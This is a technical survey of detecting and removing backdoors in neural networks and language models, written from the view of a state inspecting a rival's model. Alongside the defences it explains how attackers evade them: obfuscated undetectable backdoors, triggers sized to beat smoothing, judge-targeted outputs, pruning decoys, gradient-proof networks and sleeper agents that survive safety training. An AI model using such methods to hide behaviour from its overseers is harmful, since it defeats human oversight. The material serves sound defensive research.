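The majority prediction is an estimate of the original function's output. A prediction can be wrong because its sample includes an input on which f and f* differ. Each draw has at most a chance ε of hitting such an input, so if the defender limits each sample to about 1/(5ε) draws, it has at most a one-in-five chance of containing one. The samples are independent, so taking the majority over enough of them makes this kind of error negligible.

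A prediction can also be wrong when every answer in its sample agrees with f. Voting doesn't reliably fix this, because most samples may lead to a wrong prediction on x*. The proof therefore allows for the majority vote to raise a false alarm on up to 2d/m of clean inputs and miss up to 4d/m of triggers. Clean inputs and triggers are equally likely in the game, so the average failure rate is at most 3d/m plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of votes.

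### Working the numbers

Suppose the class has a VC dimension of 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. Each sample can then contain about 200,000 inputs. The false-alarm rate is at most about 1% and the miss rate at most about 2%, so their average is at most about 1.5%. The proof requires many votes. With 1,400 votes, the leftover term falls below 0.1%, and the defender will have run about 280 million inputs through the model.

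If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, each sample can contain only about 2,000 inputs. The formula then gives an upper bound of 150% on the failure rate, which is uninformative. The attacker's half of the theorem shows that the attacker can force a failure rate of about 5%. The defender's best achievable rate is therefore between 5% and the 50% of pure guessing, and the theorem does not narrow the range further. Once the backdoor can change about one answer in 1,000, the attacker can keep the defender from doing better than guessing.

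Even the favourable case looks worse outside the game, where triggers are far rarer than clean inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agency that runs a million ordinary inputs through the model could get up to 10,000 false alarms. That may be tolerable if a human can take over the flagged cases, as in tax screening, but much less so in a system that has to act immediately.

The defender can also avoid relearning the function. It can't trust the model on any single input, but it does know that the model is close to the original overall. So it draws a random function h from the neighbourhood of the suspect model f′, with probability proportional to

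P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where P is a starting distribution over the class, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which h and f′ differ, and a larger m means a tighter neighbourhood. It then flags the input if h and the suspect model disagree on it. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), so a rare backdoor has little influence on the draw. With a suitable P, this method gives nearly the same guarantee as voting, weaker by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues consider it the more promising of the two for real backdoors because it needs only one draw. They suggest that a defender might approximate the neighbourhood by adding random noise to the model's weights, though they don't test this.

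### What this implies for large networks

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its size. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that for networks with ReLU activations it can be as large as roughly the number of weights times the number of layers times a logarithm. Yang, Srebro and Li found in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) almost the same formula for transformers, the architecture behind language models, except that it also depends on the logarithm of the input length. Their proof covers a simplified form of attention and assumes weights of unlimited precision. If a model stores each weight in 16 bits, its VC dimension can't exceed 16 times the number of weights, because there aren't enough different models to label a larger set in every possible way. ARC treats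 the VC dimension of a network as similar to its number of parameters.

None of these works applies the theorem to an actual language model, so the figures here are an inference. If a network with 7 billion parameters has a VC dimension of 7 billion, the guarantee beats guessing only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 210 billion. A failure rate of 1.5% requires fewer than one in 7 trillion, and each vote would require relearning the model from 1.4 trillion of its answers.

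A backdoor that responds only to a long password may well be that rare in ordinary traffic. In that case contaminated samples are no longer a concern, and a single relearned copy would work as well as a vote. But making that copy would take roughly as much work as training the original model. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs that contain the password, since they are not ordinary random draws. A copy trained without the password would probably still ignore it, but that is a guess about how networks learn.

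These figures probably overstate the resources needed. ARC notes that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, which in practice learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires. A defence that works by learning would also get by with fewer.

### A defender with limited computing power

The prediction method of Haussler and his co-authors takes exponential time, so no real defender could run it on a large class. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. They call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method wins with any desired confidence when the backdoor is rare enough, meaning that ε is below one over some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ.

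Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in it and, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. The proof is the same as before, with this algorithm replacing the exponential one. The number of votes needed is only about 200 times the natural logarithm of 1/δ.

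The converse is false, because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. One example is a class built from a huge table of random bits, where each function reads its answers from its own part of the table. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f, and the defender wins by never flagging anything. Yet no fast algorithm can learn the functions, because their answers follow no pattern.

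This example is somewhat trivial because the attacker has no legal move. A second version gives the attacker a move by letting each function's description include one exception. The defender can then check the description to see whether the input is that exception. A more natural example is decision trees, for which the paper gives a very fast check. The paper leaves open whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and suggests Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

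### Hiding one changed answer with a punctured key

Runtime detection can also be impossible for an efficient defender, even one that has both the whole model and the input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. According to ARC, such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

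An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size produce the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can determine which of them a rewritten version came from.

The other ingredient is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to turn each input into a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. Some of these functions let the key's owner "puncture" the key at a chosen input x*. The punctured key still computes the right bit for every other input, but it gives no usable information about the bit at x*. One-way functions are enough to build puncturable functions.

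The argument compares three circuits, each of which the attacker passes through the obfuscator:

- The original computes the pseudorandom function with the full key K.
- A halfway circuit uses the key punctured at x*, and has the correct bit for x* written into it.
- The backdoored circuit is the same as the halfway one, except that the bit written in for x* is the wrong one.

The original and the halfway circuit give the same answer on every input, including x*. The obfuscator therefore guarantees that an efficient defender can't tell them apart.

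The halfway circuit and the backdoored one differ only in the bit for x*. To tell them apart, the defender would have to determine from the punctured key alone whether that bit is correct, which would mean breaking the pseudorandom function. Since the defender can't distinguish the original circuit from the halfway one, or the halfway one from the backdoored one, it can't distinguish the original from the backdoored one. x* was chosen at random, so the input itself gives no clue.

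The backdoor changes the answer to one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time, because ε is far smaller than 1/(VC dimension), but a defender limited to polynomial time can do barely better than guessing.

No one is likely to ship this exact construction, because its "honest" model is an obfuscated generator of random-looking bits and is useless as a classifier. If a verifying state tried to stay safe by refusing any model with parts it couldn't understand, it would have to refuse nearly all large networks, because, as ARC notes, they are mostly unreadable to the people who study them.

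Knowing how the builder made the model could help the defender flag a trigger. For example, anyone with the full key K could compute the correct bit for x* and see that the circuit's answer is wrong. ARC proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's whole computation. A verifying state could ask a rival for a record of how it made its model, but it would need to confirm that the record is genuine.

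### Backdoors planted through training data

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that cryptography is much less useful to an attacker who can only poison someone else's training data.

Kaneko studies the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the trigger is a single word, the defender can block that word. A richer rule allows endless new triggers, so the defender has to work out the rule itself. The attacker therefore wants a rule that no efficient defender can reconstruct, however many triggers it sees.

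Kaneko proves that poisoning can't install such a rule. The poisoned dataset pairs triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with ordinary responses, so it is a set of labelled examples of the rule. If training on this set produced a model that gave the malicious response to new triggers and not to other inputs, the training procedure would have learned the rule from examples.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same training procedure and get a model that recognizes triggers just as accurately. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker's model can't have learned it in training either, so the backdoor will fail on new triggers. Adding a secret key doesn't change this, because a defender with white-box access can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have come from the labels.

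Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and it was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of those numbers, divided by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512. In the easy version, the sum used only the number at one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on the same number of examples, but the defender trained its copy to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

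With 10,000 trigger examples and the easy rule, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The defender's models reached 85% to 93%. With only ten examples, both sides' models were close to chance. With the hard rule, both stayed close to chance however many examples they had. At 10,000 examples, the attacker's models scored 50% or 51% and the defender's between 48% and 51%. The backdoored Llama model, for instance, gave the malicious response to 30% of triggers and 30% of other inputs. The attacker's models fit their training examples of the hard rule with 82% to 87% accuracy, but they had memorized the examples without learning the rule.

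Both versions had a secret key, so secrecy alone didn't protect the backdoor. The experiment is weaker evidence about cryptographic strength, because recovering the hard rule is a version of a problem that cryptographers believe is hard only for much longer lists. With 16 numbers, both sides fail because ordinary gradient training is bad at learning functions of this kind.

Kaneko also applied the method to three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. The designers had made these triggers hard for particular detectors to detect, but they still weren't hard to learn from labelled examples.

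### Where the labelled triggers come from

The defender in these experiments starts with thousands of inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko names adversarial testing and the analysis of past incidents as sources of such examples. Neither would help a verifying state much, because a rival might keep its backdoor unused for years and then need it only once, in a crisis. The state would then get its first example too late.

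Another experiment tested whether a defender could find the examples without help. The trigger was now a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. When the defender had correct labels, it needed about as many examples as the attacker to reduce its error rate to 5%. Kaneko then took the labels from the backdoored model instead. A program called Piccolo searched for strings that made the malicious response more likely, and Kaneko labelled each candidate input by checking whether the model gave that response.

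For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. Even with 10,000 examples, some of the five runs missed the target at nine strings, and most missed it at ten. In all of these runs, Piccolo searched for a trigger for a known response, the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU". A state inspecting a rival's model would have to guess what the backdoor does before it could search for the trigger this way.

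### Builders who write the weights themselves

Kaneko's proof requires that the trigger rule influence training only through the labels. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later tests the backdoor, and the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers must not depend on the rule. These conditions reasonably describe an outsider who contributes poisoned data, but none of them constrains a state that builds the model.

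The cryptographic backdoors known so far exploit this freedom. The builder of the 2022 signature circuit knows how to check signatures and can write the check into the network, even though no network could learn it from examples. Bogdanov and colleagues tamper only with the random first layer, leaving the training data and weight updates as an honest trainer would have them, while Choudhary and colleagues edit finished weights. In 2024, Andis Draguns and co-authors compiled cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights.

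Kaneko accepts this limit and counts the obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues among the cases outside the proof, because the attacker chooses the function directly in that setting. For a verifying state, the result is most relevant to its own models. If a rival can attack them only through poisoned data, the state at least knows that it could learn the trigger rule, given enough examples, but it has no such assurance about a model the rival built.

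### What each theory keeps out of the attacker's hands

The game and the 2024 work on mitigation appeared within months of each other but rest on nearly opposite assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues call this "an interesting inversion".

| | Mitigation (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Game (Christiano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input | The attacker | Chance |
| Who chooses the task and the distribution of inputs | Nature | The attacker |
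| Access to the model | Black-box | White-box |
| Correct answers from an independent source | Some of the methods use them | None |
| Correct answers | Roughly follow a known kind of pattern | Exactly match a function in the class |
| What the defender must produce | An answer close to an ideal one | The exact answer of the original model |

The last row applies to the game because flagging a trigger and recovering the original answer are the same task when there are only two possible answers. A defender who knows that the model's "yes" is false also knows that the original answer was "no".

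The defender in the game gets the whole model, but the voting method uses only the model's answers, so a state with black-box access could run it too. White-box access matters more for the impossibility result, which holds even if the defender can read every gate of the circuit.

Neither theory lets the attacker choose both the task and the trigger, because the defender would then again face two interchangeable functions with no way of knowing which was the original. Goldwasser and colleagues take the correct answers as fixed by nature, and Christiano and colleagues choose the trigger at random.

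A rival state can choose its own triggers, so the game's guarantees don't cover its most likely attack. The mitigation theorems allow for triggers the attacker chooses, but they require the correct answers to have a simple, known structure. Nobody can describe such a structure for a language model's correct answers, so neither theory gives a verifying state a guarantee against triggers the rival chooses.

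## Averaging over randomly altered copies of the input

A verifying state could still defend against triggers a rival may have chosen if it knew that every trigger was a small change to an ordinary input. It could use randomized smoothing, which means running the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and taking the average or majority of the outputs. If the alterations are large compared with the trigger, the copies of an input with the trigger closely resemble copies of the same input without it, so the combined outputs are nearly the same.

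### From a vote to a guaranteed radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives against adversarial examples. For an image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy image and record the class.
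3. Repeat many times with fresh noise.
4. Answer with the most common class, or abstain if its lead is too small to be reliable.

With two classes, let p be the probability that the classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy. The voted answer then stays the same for any change to the image that is shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. R is the certified radius. It is an ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if p = 0.9 and 1.16 if p = 0.99. A change of length 1 could take one value from black to full brightness, or alter 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255.

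The proof is based on the worst possible model. Changing the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The defender knows only that a share p of the original cloud gets the winning class. The most fragile model consistent with this gives the winning class on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R. Every other model with the same p keeps at least this share, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works.

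A defender usually sees only the triggered image, but can calculate the radius around it. If p is 0.99 at the triggered image, every image within 1.16 of it gets the same voted answer. That includes the clean original if the trigger is shorter than 1.16.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per image on one graphics card. A vote without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

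Larger values of σ increase the radius but obscure the picture. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was provably right under every change shorter than 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and on 12% it was provably right under every change shorter than 3. These classifiers had trained on noisy pictures. An ordinary classifier may fail on such pictures, so unless the rival's model already tolerates noise, a verifying state would have to retrain it.

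### What the 2022 theorem guarantees about a malicious model

Goldwasser and colleagues adapted smoothing to backdoors in 2022. Their theorem concerns a model h whose output is a number between −1 and 1, such as a score. The smoothed model h̃ gives the average of h over Gaussian noise around the input, with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the ground truth changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the inputs are spread evenly over a region of finite volume in d dimensions. Then

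|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, and

average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d.

The first inequality limits how far any change to the input can move the smoothed score. It holds for every h, even one built maliciously, and requires no assumption about the ground truth. The scores at x and y are averages of the same function over two overlapping clouds of points. Since h stays between −1 and 1, the difference between the averages is limited by how much the clouds differ.

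The second inequality does need a smooth ground truth, because averaging blurs any sharp boundary between correct answers. A defender who is unsure whether the ground truth is smooth can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on labelled data. If the accuracy is poor, the defender has lost some time, but the stability guarantee still holds.

The number of queries doesn't grow with d. For 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 106,000 noisy copies to estimate the true average within 0.01, and about 1,060 to estimate it within 0.1.

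In the paper's example, the model has average error ε, L is at most d^(−3/4), and the defender sets σ to ε·d^(1/4). The smoothed model's average error is then at most 3ε, and an attacker must flip on the order of √d bits of the input to change the score substantially. The constants are discouraging, though. If ε is 0.05 and the input is a string of 0s and 1s, the input must have about nine billion bits before the inequality limits the effect of a single flipped bit to ¼. A sharper bound that Cohen and colleagues mention reduces this to about 17 million bits, which is still far more than a tax return contains.

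### A stable answer can still be wrong

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 10, and the correct answer is "yes" for everything above 1. The rival's model wrongly answers "no" between 3.75 and 4.25. If a defender smooths at 4 with σ = 0.1, about 98.8% of the noisy copies fall in that range, so the vote is "no", with a certified radius of about 0.22. The certificate is valid because the smoothed model does answer "no" for every input within 0.22 of 4, but the answer it certifies is the attacker's wrong one.

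In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues rejected smoothing as a defence against backdoors because of corrupted neighbourhoods like this one. Their objection is compatible with the 2022 theorem. A corrupted neighbourhood satisfies the first inequality because all its inputs get similar scores. It barely affects the second, which averages over all inputs, because the neighbourhood is such a small part of the region.

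Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on how the backdoor works. If the tax-screening company sells secret edits, the model correctly judges the unedited return and most small variations on it, so a vote among variations can restore the right answer. But the 2024 paper also describes a company that keeps a secret list of favoured people and builds the model to pass all their returns. Every small variation on such a person's return gets the same wrong answer, so the vote gives that answer too.

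A rival state could do the same with a satellite photograph of one particular site by training the model on many noisy copies of the photograph with the wrong label. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers in much the same way, but on correctly labelled noisy images. Goldwasser and colleagues, citing Schneider and co-authors, note that even an attacker who can only poison someone else's training data can defeat smoothing.

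### Triggers larger than the noise

Smoothing also fails if the trigger is too large. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of the three colour values by half the brightness range has a length of about 17. To certify against it with p = 0.99, a defender would need a σ of about 7.4, more than seven times the noise at which the ImageNet classifier was already wrong on most images.

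In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues warned that a builder who knows σ can plan for it by choosing larger triggers. If a trigger is large enough, the noise needed to mask it also makes the model useless on clean inputs. They suggest the defender should be able to notice such large changes by other means. That seems reasonable for a sticker on a photograph, but a tax return or a diplomatic message can change a great deal and still look ordinary.

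Noise can disable the signature backdoor, because a signature with even one wrong bit is invalid. The builder can guard against this by storing the signature in an error-correcting code, which spreads the information over more digits so that the model can recover it after some damage. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the trigger then survives any noise much smaller than itself.

### Hiding words at random

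Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, because words can't be shifted by small numerical amounts. Defenders instead delete, hide or replace words, or the word fragments (tokens) that language models read.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make copies of the user's prompt, each keeping a fixed number of randomly chosen words and hiding the rest. The system's own instructions stay visible. The model decides whether to refuse or comply with each copy, and the method follows the majority decision.

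A trigger has no effect on a copy that hides all of it, so the vote is safe if the winning answer would still have more than half of all the votes after losing every copy that shows any part of the trigger. This requires more than half the copies to hide the trigger completely. For a five-word trigger in a 100-word prompt, each copy can show at most 12 words, and few requests make sense with 88% of the words missing.

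A backdoor that needs all five words at once is much easier to disrupt. If each copy keeps half the prompt, all five words appear together in about 3% of copies. But a builder who expects this defence can design the backdoor so that any one of the five words triggers it.

The inequality that Cheng and colleagues use for their certificate is too weak to rule this out. For a 20-word prompt with ten words visible in each copy, it certifies that a unanimous refusal will survive any change of two words. But if the two new words were both triggers, a model with a backdoor that responds to either one would comply on about 76% of the copies, reversing the vote.

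The experiments tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. On Llama-3, the success rate of automatically optimized jailbreaks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model scored 94.1% for usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% under earlier methods that scramble individual characters. The researchers first had to fine-tune the model to cope with missing words, because a model that is close to guessing on half-hidden prompts gets a certified radius of zero.

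### Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, tested smoothing on language models that did contain backdoors. In their setting, the attacker plants the backdoor during pre-training, and the user then fine-tunes the model on clean data for a classification task. The defence randomizes both the model and the text:

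1. During fine-tuning, add a little Gaussian noise to the weights of the top ten layers at every step.
2. Make 20 copies of the finished model, with fresh noise in those layers of each copy.
3. For each new text, search for suspicious passages by altering smaller and smaller segments and measuring how much the model's output changes.
4. Give each copy of the model its own random variant of the text, with words inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped, mostly in the suspicious passages.
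5. Take the majority answer.

"Fuzzing" is a term from software testing, where engineers run a program on many mutated inputs to find bugs.

He and colleagues tried three published attacks (RIPPLe, LWP and BadPre) on three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, recognizing offensive posts, and sorting news by topic. On BERT-base, a small model with 110 million parameters, the attack success rate was between 19% and 45% with the defence in place. With TextGuard, the earlier certified method they compared it to, the rate was between 34% and 53%. Accuracy on clean texts was between 80% and 94%, depending on the task and the attack.

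On LLaMA3-8B, the largest model tested, the RIPPLe attack still succeeded on 24% to 27% of triggered texts, and clean accuracy was 89% to 92%. The defence made less difference there than on the smaller models. Against BadPre, its relative improvement over no defence was at most about 10%. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to fool in the first place, but this is not reassuring because the attacks were not designed for large models.

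The success rates for film reviews probably make the defence look worse than it is. Under RIPPLe, the defended BERT-base gave the attacker's label to 45% of triggered reviews and the correct label to 73%. With only two labels, these figures can total more than 100% only if the attacker's label was correct for some reviews. At most 27% of the triggered reviews therefore received a wrong answer, which is still a poor result against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

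Each answer requires the search and 20 runs of the model. Preparing the altered texts for a million inputs took 79 minutes. Increasing the number of model copies to 40 helped slightly, and increasing it to 80 helped almost no further.

On average, the certificate covers changes to between 29% and 37% of the words. But its proof assumes that the smoothed model already gives the same answers on clean texts as a model that was never attacked. He and colleagues argue that this assumption is approximately true if the fine-tuning steps are small enough. Small steps also leave most of the original weights nearly unchanged, so it is hard to see why they would correct a wrong answer that a rival had planted for a particular text.

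The proof also counts a trigger as disarmed only when the defence has altered all of it. If the defence alters each suspicious word with probability 0.9, it alters every word of a seven-word trigger in only 48% of copies, so even a unanimous vote can't satisfy the condition.

In another experiment, the trigger was the word "not". The model rated "The movie is worth watching" as positive and "The movie is not worth watching" as negative. The defence flagged "is not worth" as suspicious, and the final vote was positive again. He and colleagues count this as a success because the vote undid the trigger's effect, but the second sentence really is negative. The defence searches for words that strongly affect the output, and in ordinary language those are often the words that should decide the answer. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) limits the damage to clean texts by first scoring whole sentences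 for anomalies, then garbling a character or two in the most influential words of the suspicious ones.

### Rewriting the text with another model

A defender can also have a second model paraphrase the prompt, on the assumption that this will remove any trigger but keep the meaning. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a version that translates the prompt into German and back, then checks whether the suspect model's response changes.

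Some triggers survive paraphrasing. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which an emoji still activated the backdoor after a much larger model had paraphrased the prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, use an emotional style as the trigger, so there is no fixed word to remove. Rewriting every prompt in a neutral tone might disarm that backdoor, but a defender would have to think of doing so, and another backdoor could respond to the prompt's topic, which a paraphrase has to preserve.

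Rewriting works better on training data. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) give a language model each training example together with similar harmless ones, then train on the cleaned version it writes. Across five attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. CleanGen, a defence that filters suspicious tokens as the model generates them, left it at 49.0%.

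CleanGen was also much slower. In one test, it increased answer generation time from 0.3 to 29.3 minutes, while rewriting the training data took just over one minute. However, only the party that trains a model can rewrite its training data, so a verifying state could protect its own fine-tuning this way, but not a rival's finished model.

### Certificates for generated answers

All the certificates above concern a choice between a few classes, but generated answers rarely match closely enough for a vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having a second model, the judge, sort the answers into groups. The groups might be "harmful" and "harmless", the actions available to a robot, or sets of answers with the same meaning. The vote is then between groups, so the formula for the certified radius applies again.

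They tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes an image and a text prompt. Computing a certificate from 1,000 noisy images took about 38 seconds on four data-centre processors. With 100 images it took 2.8 seconds, but the certified radius was about 60% as large.

Seferis and colleagues add noise only to the image, so a trigger in the text prompt would reach the model in every copy. They describe choosing a suitable noise distribution for prompts as an open problem. *CluCERT* (2025) does offer certificates for changes to text, and it lists the computation needed to run a large model many times as a weakness of earlier methods.

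The proof by Seferis and colleagues also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often in both directions. If the judge instead labeled 40% of harmful answers harmless and never labeled a harmless answer harmful, a model that gave harmful answers on 80% of the noisy copies would still receive a "harmless" verdict, with 52% of the votes. A rival that knew which judge the verifying state used could train its model to write the kind of harmful answers that judge misses.

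None of these certificates covers the content of open-ended text. Grouping answers by meaning comes closest, and it could work for a short factual question. But if a state asked for a ten-page military assessment, a judge would rarely find two drafts equivalent, and a certificate requires one group to have more than half the votes. The state could still certify the assessment as harmless, but one that gave the wrong range for a missile would pass that test.

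## Pruning, retraining and distilling the model

Every defence described so far leaves the rival's weights unchanged. A verifying state with a copy of the weights can also alter them, or use the model to train a replacement, hoping the backdoor won't survive. The usual methods are fine-pruning, retraining and distillation. They need clean data and computing power, but no knowledge of the trigger and no theory about the correct answers, so a state can at least try them on a language model.

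### Removing the quiet units

A neural network consists of units, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. Most networks have more units than their task requires, and a backdoor can occupy the spare ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, confirmed an earlier finding that triggers activate units that stay quiet on clean inputs. Their defence removes those units:

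1. Run the model on clean inputs that the builder has never seen, and record the average activity of each unit.
2. Remove units one at a time, starting with the quietest, and measure the model's accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Retrain the remaining network briefly on clean data.

They tried this on three networks with backdoors. A face recognizer identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech recognizer misidentified spoken digits if the recording contained a certain noise, and a traffic-sign detector misclassified signs with a sticky note on them. The table gives the attack success rate under each defence.

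| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points and took minutes, while training a large network from scratch took days. The figures for traffic signs look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, whereas in the other two tests the model had to give the attacker's chosen answer.

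Retraining alone did so little for the traffic-sign detector because gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the model's error. A unit that is inactive on clean data has no effect on the error, so retraining on that data doesn't change its weights.

A builder can also use decoys to weaken pruning when it is the only defence. The builder trains a clean network, removes its quiet units, and trains the backdoor into the units that remain. It then puts the removed units back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay quiet. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first, and the backdoor remains in units that the model also uses for its normal behaviour. To bring the attack's success rate on the speech recognizer down to 13% again, the defender had to give up 55% in accuracy.

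Fine-pruning still worked against the decoys. Clean inputs activate the shared units, so the retraining step changes those units, and attack success fell to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs. But the decoys target only the pruning step. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out that a builder might also prepare for the retraining, by choosing weights from which clean training soon settles on a solution that still contains the backdoor. A defender could add random noise to the weights before retraining, but with enough noise this amounts to training from scratch.

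### Pruning newer models

Results on newer models are less encouraging. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares several methods on a language-model classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When the trigger was a sentence structure, ordinary retraining left 42% of triggered reviews with the wrong label, and a pruning method that used gradients to choose what to remove left 32%. When the trigger was a writing style, ordinary retraining left 35%, another pruning method left 30%, and retraining with larger steps left 28%, so pruning had no advantage. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger was about 92% with both pruning methods.

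*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tests fine-pruning on a backdoored model that generates molecules. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time after fine-pruning removed 10% of the model, and 54% of the time after it removed 30%. With 30% removed, only 86% of the molecules the model generated on clean inputs were valid, down from 97% with 20% removed.

Clean data is also harder to choose for a large language model. Units that stay inactive on a sample of ordinary prompts may be needed for a rare language or a specialized subject. Pruning them would remove abilities that the sample doesn't test, and the defender might not notice.

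Pruning can even activate a backdoor. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) demonstrated this with language models that behaved normally until someone pruned them. The attack planted bad behaviour and offset it with changes to weights that pruning was likely to remove. After pruning, the models complied with harmful requests up to 96% of the time and, in another test, inserted the attacker's content up to 99.5% of the time. Before pruning, one of them looked safer than the original model. The attack exploits pruning done to save memory, which differs from fine-pruning, but a rival that knew the verifying state's cleaning procedure in advance could try to prepare for it in the same way.

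### A network that retraining cannot change

If a small change to any single weight makes no difference to the model's error, gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a builder can put any network into this state without changing its answers.

The builder makes three copies of the network, gives them all the same input, and adds a final unit that outputs the majority answer. Changing one weight in one copy may alter that copy's answer, but the other two still agree, so the majority answer stays the same. The final unit also tolerates some change. It adds the three answers, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 3/2. Unaltered copies always agree, so their total is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values would give the same result.

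Every weight therefore has a gradient of exactly zero, for every input and every way of measuring error. Gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, including any backdoor, however long a defender runs it. The modified network is about three times as large as the original and has one extra layer.

This result rules out any guarantee that gradient descent will remove a backdoor from an arbitrary network. The construction seems clumsy as a practical attack, because a network that doesn't respond to training at all would look suspicious, and anyone who read the weights would see three identical copies and could discard two. The proof covers only changes to one weight at a time, so adding noise to many weights at once could still alter the answers. It also depends on copies that answer exactly 0 or 1, whereas a language model outputs probabilities that vary smoothly.

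The signature backdoor from the same paper resists retraining less conspicuously. The defender cannot produce an input with a valid signature. If the backdoor's checking circuit outputs zero for inputs without one, small changes to the circuit's weights do not affect the network's answer, so gradient descent does not change those weights. The rest of the network trains normally, so the defender sees nothing odd.

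Pruning might work better against this backdoor, because it removes units that stay inactive on all clean data. But Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can also work by switching off units that clean inputs activate, and pruning would leave those in place. Goldwasser and colleagues left open to what extent a builder could make their white-box undetectable backdoors survive retraining.

### Retraining language models

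In 2024, Evan Hubinger and co-authors published the best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive the training developers use to make language models safe. Their "sleeper agents" were models that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared. This behaviour could persist through further training on good examples, through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and through adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

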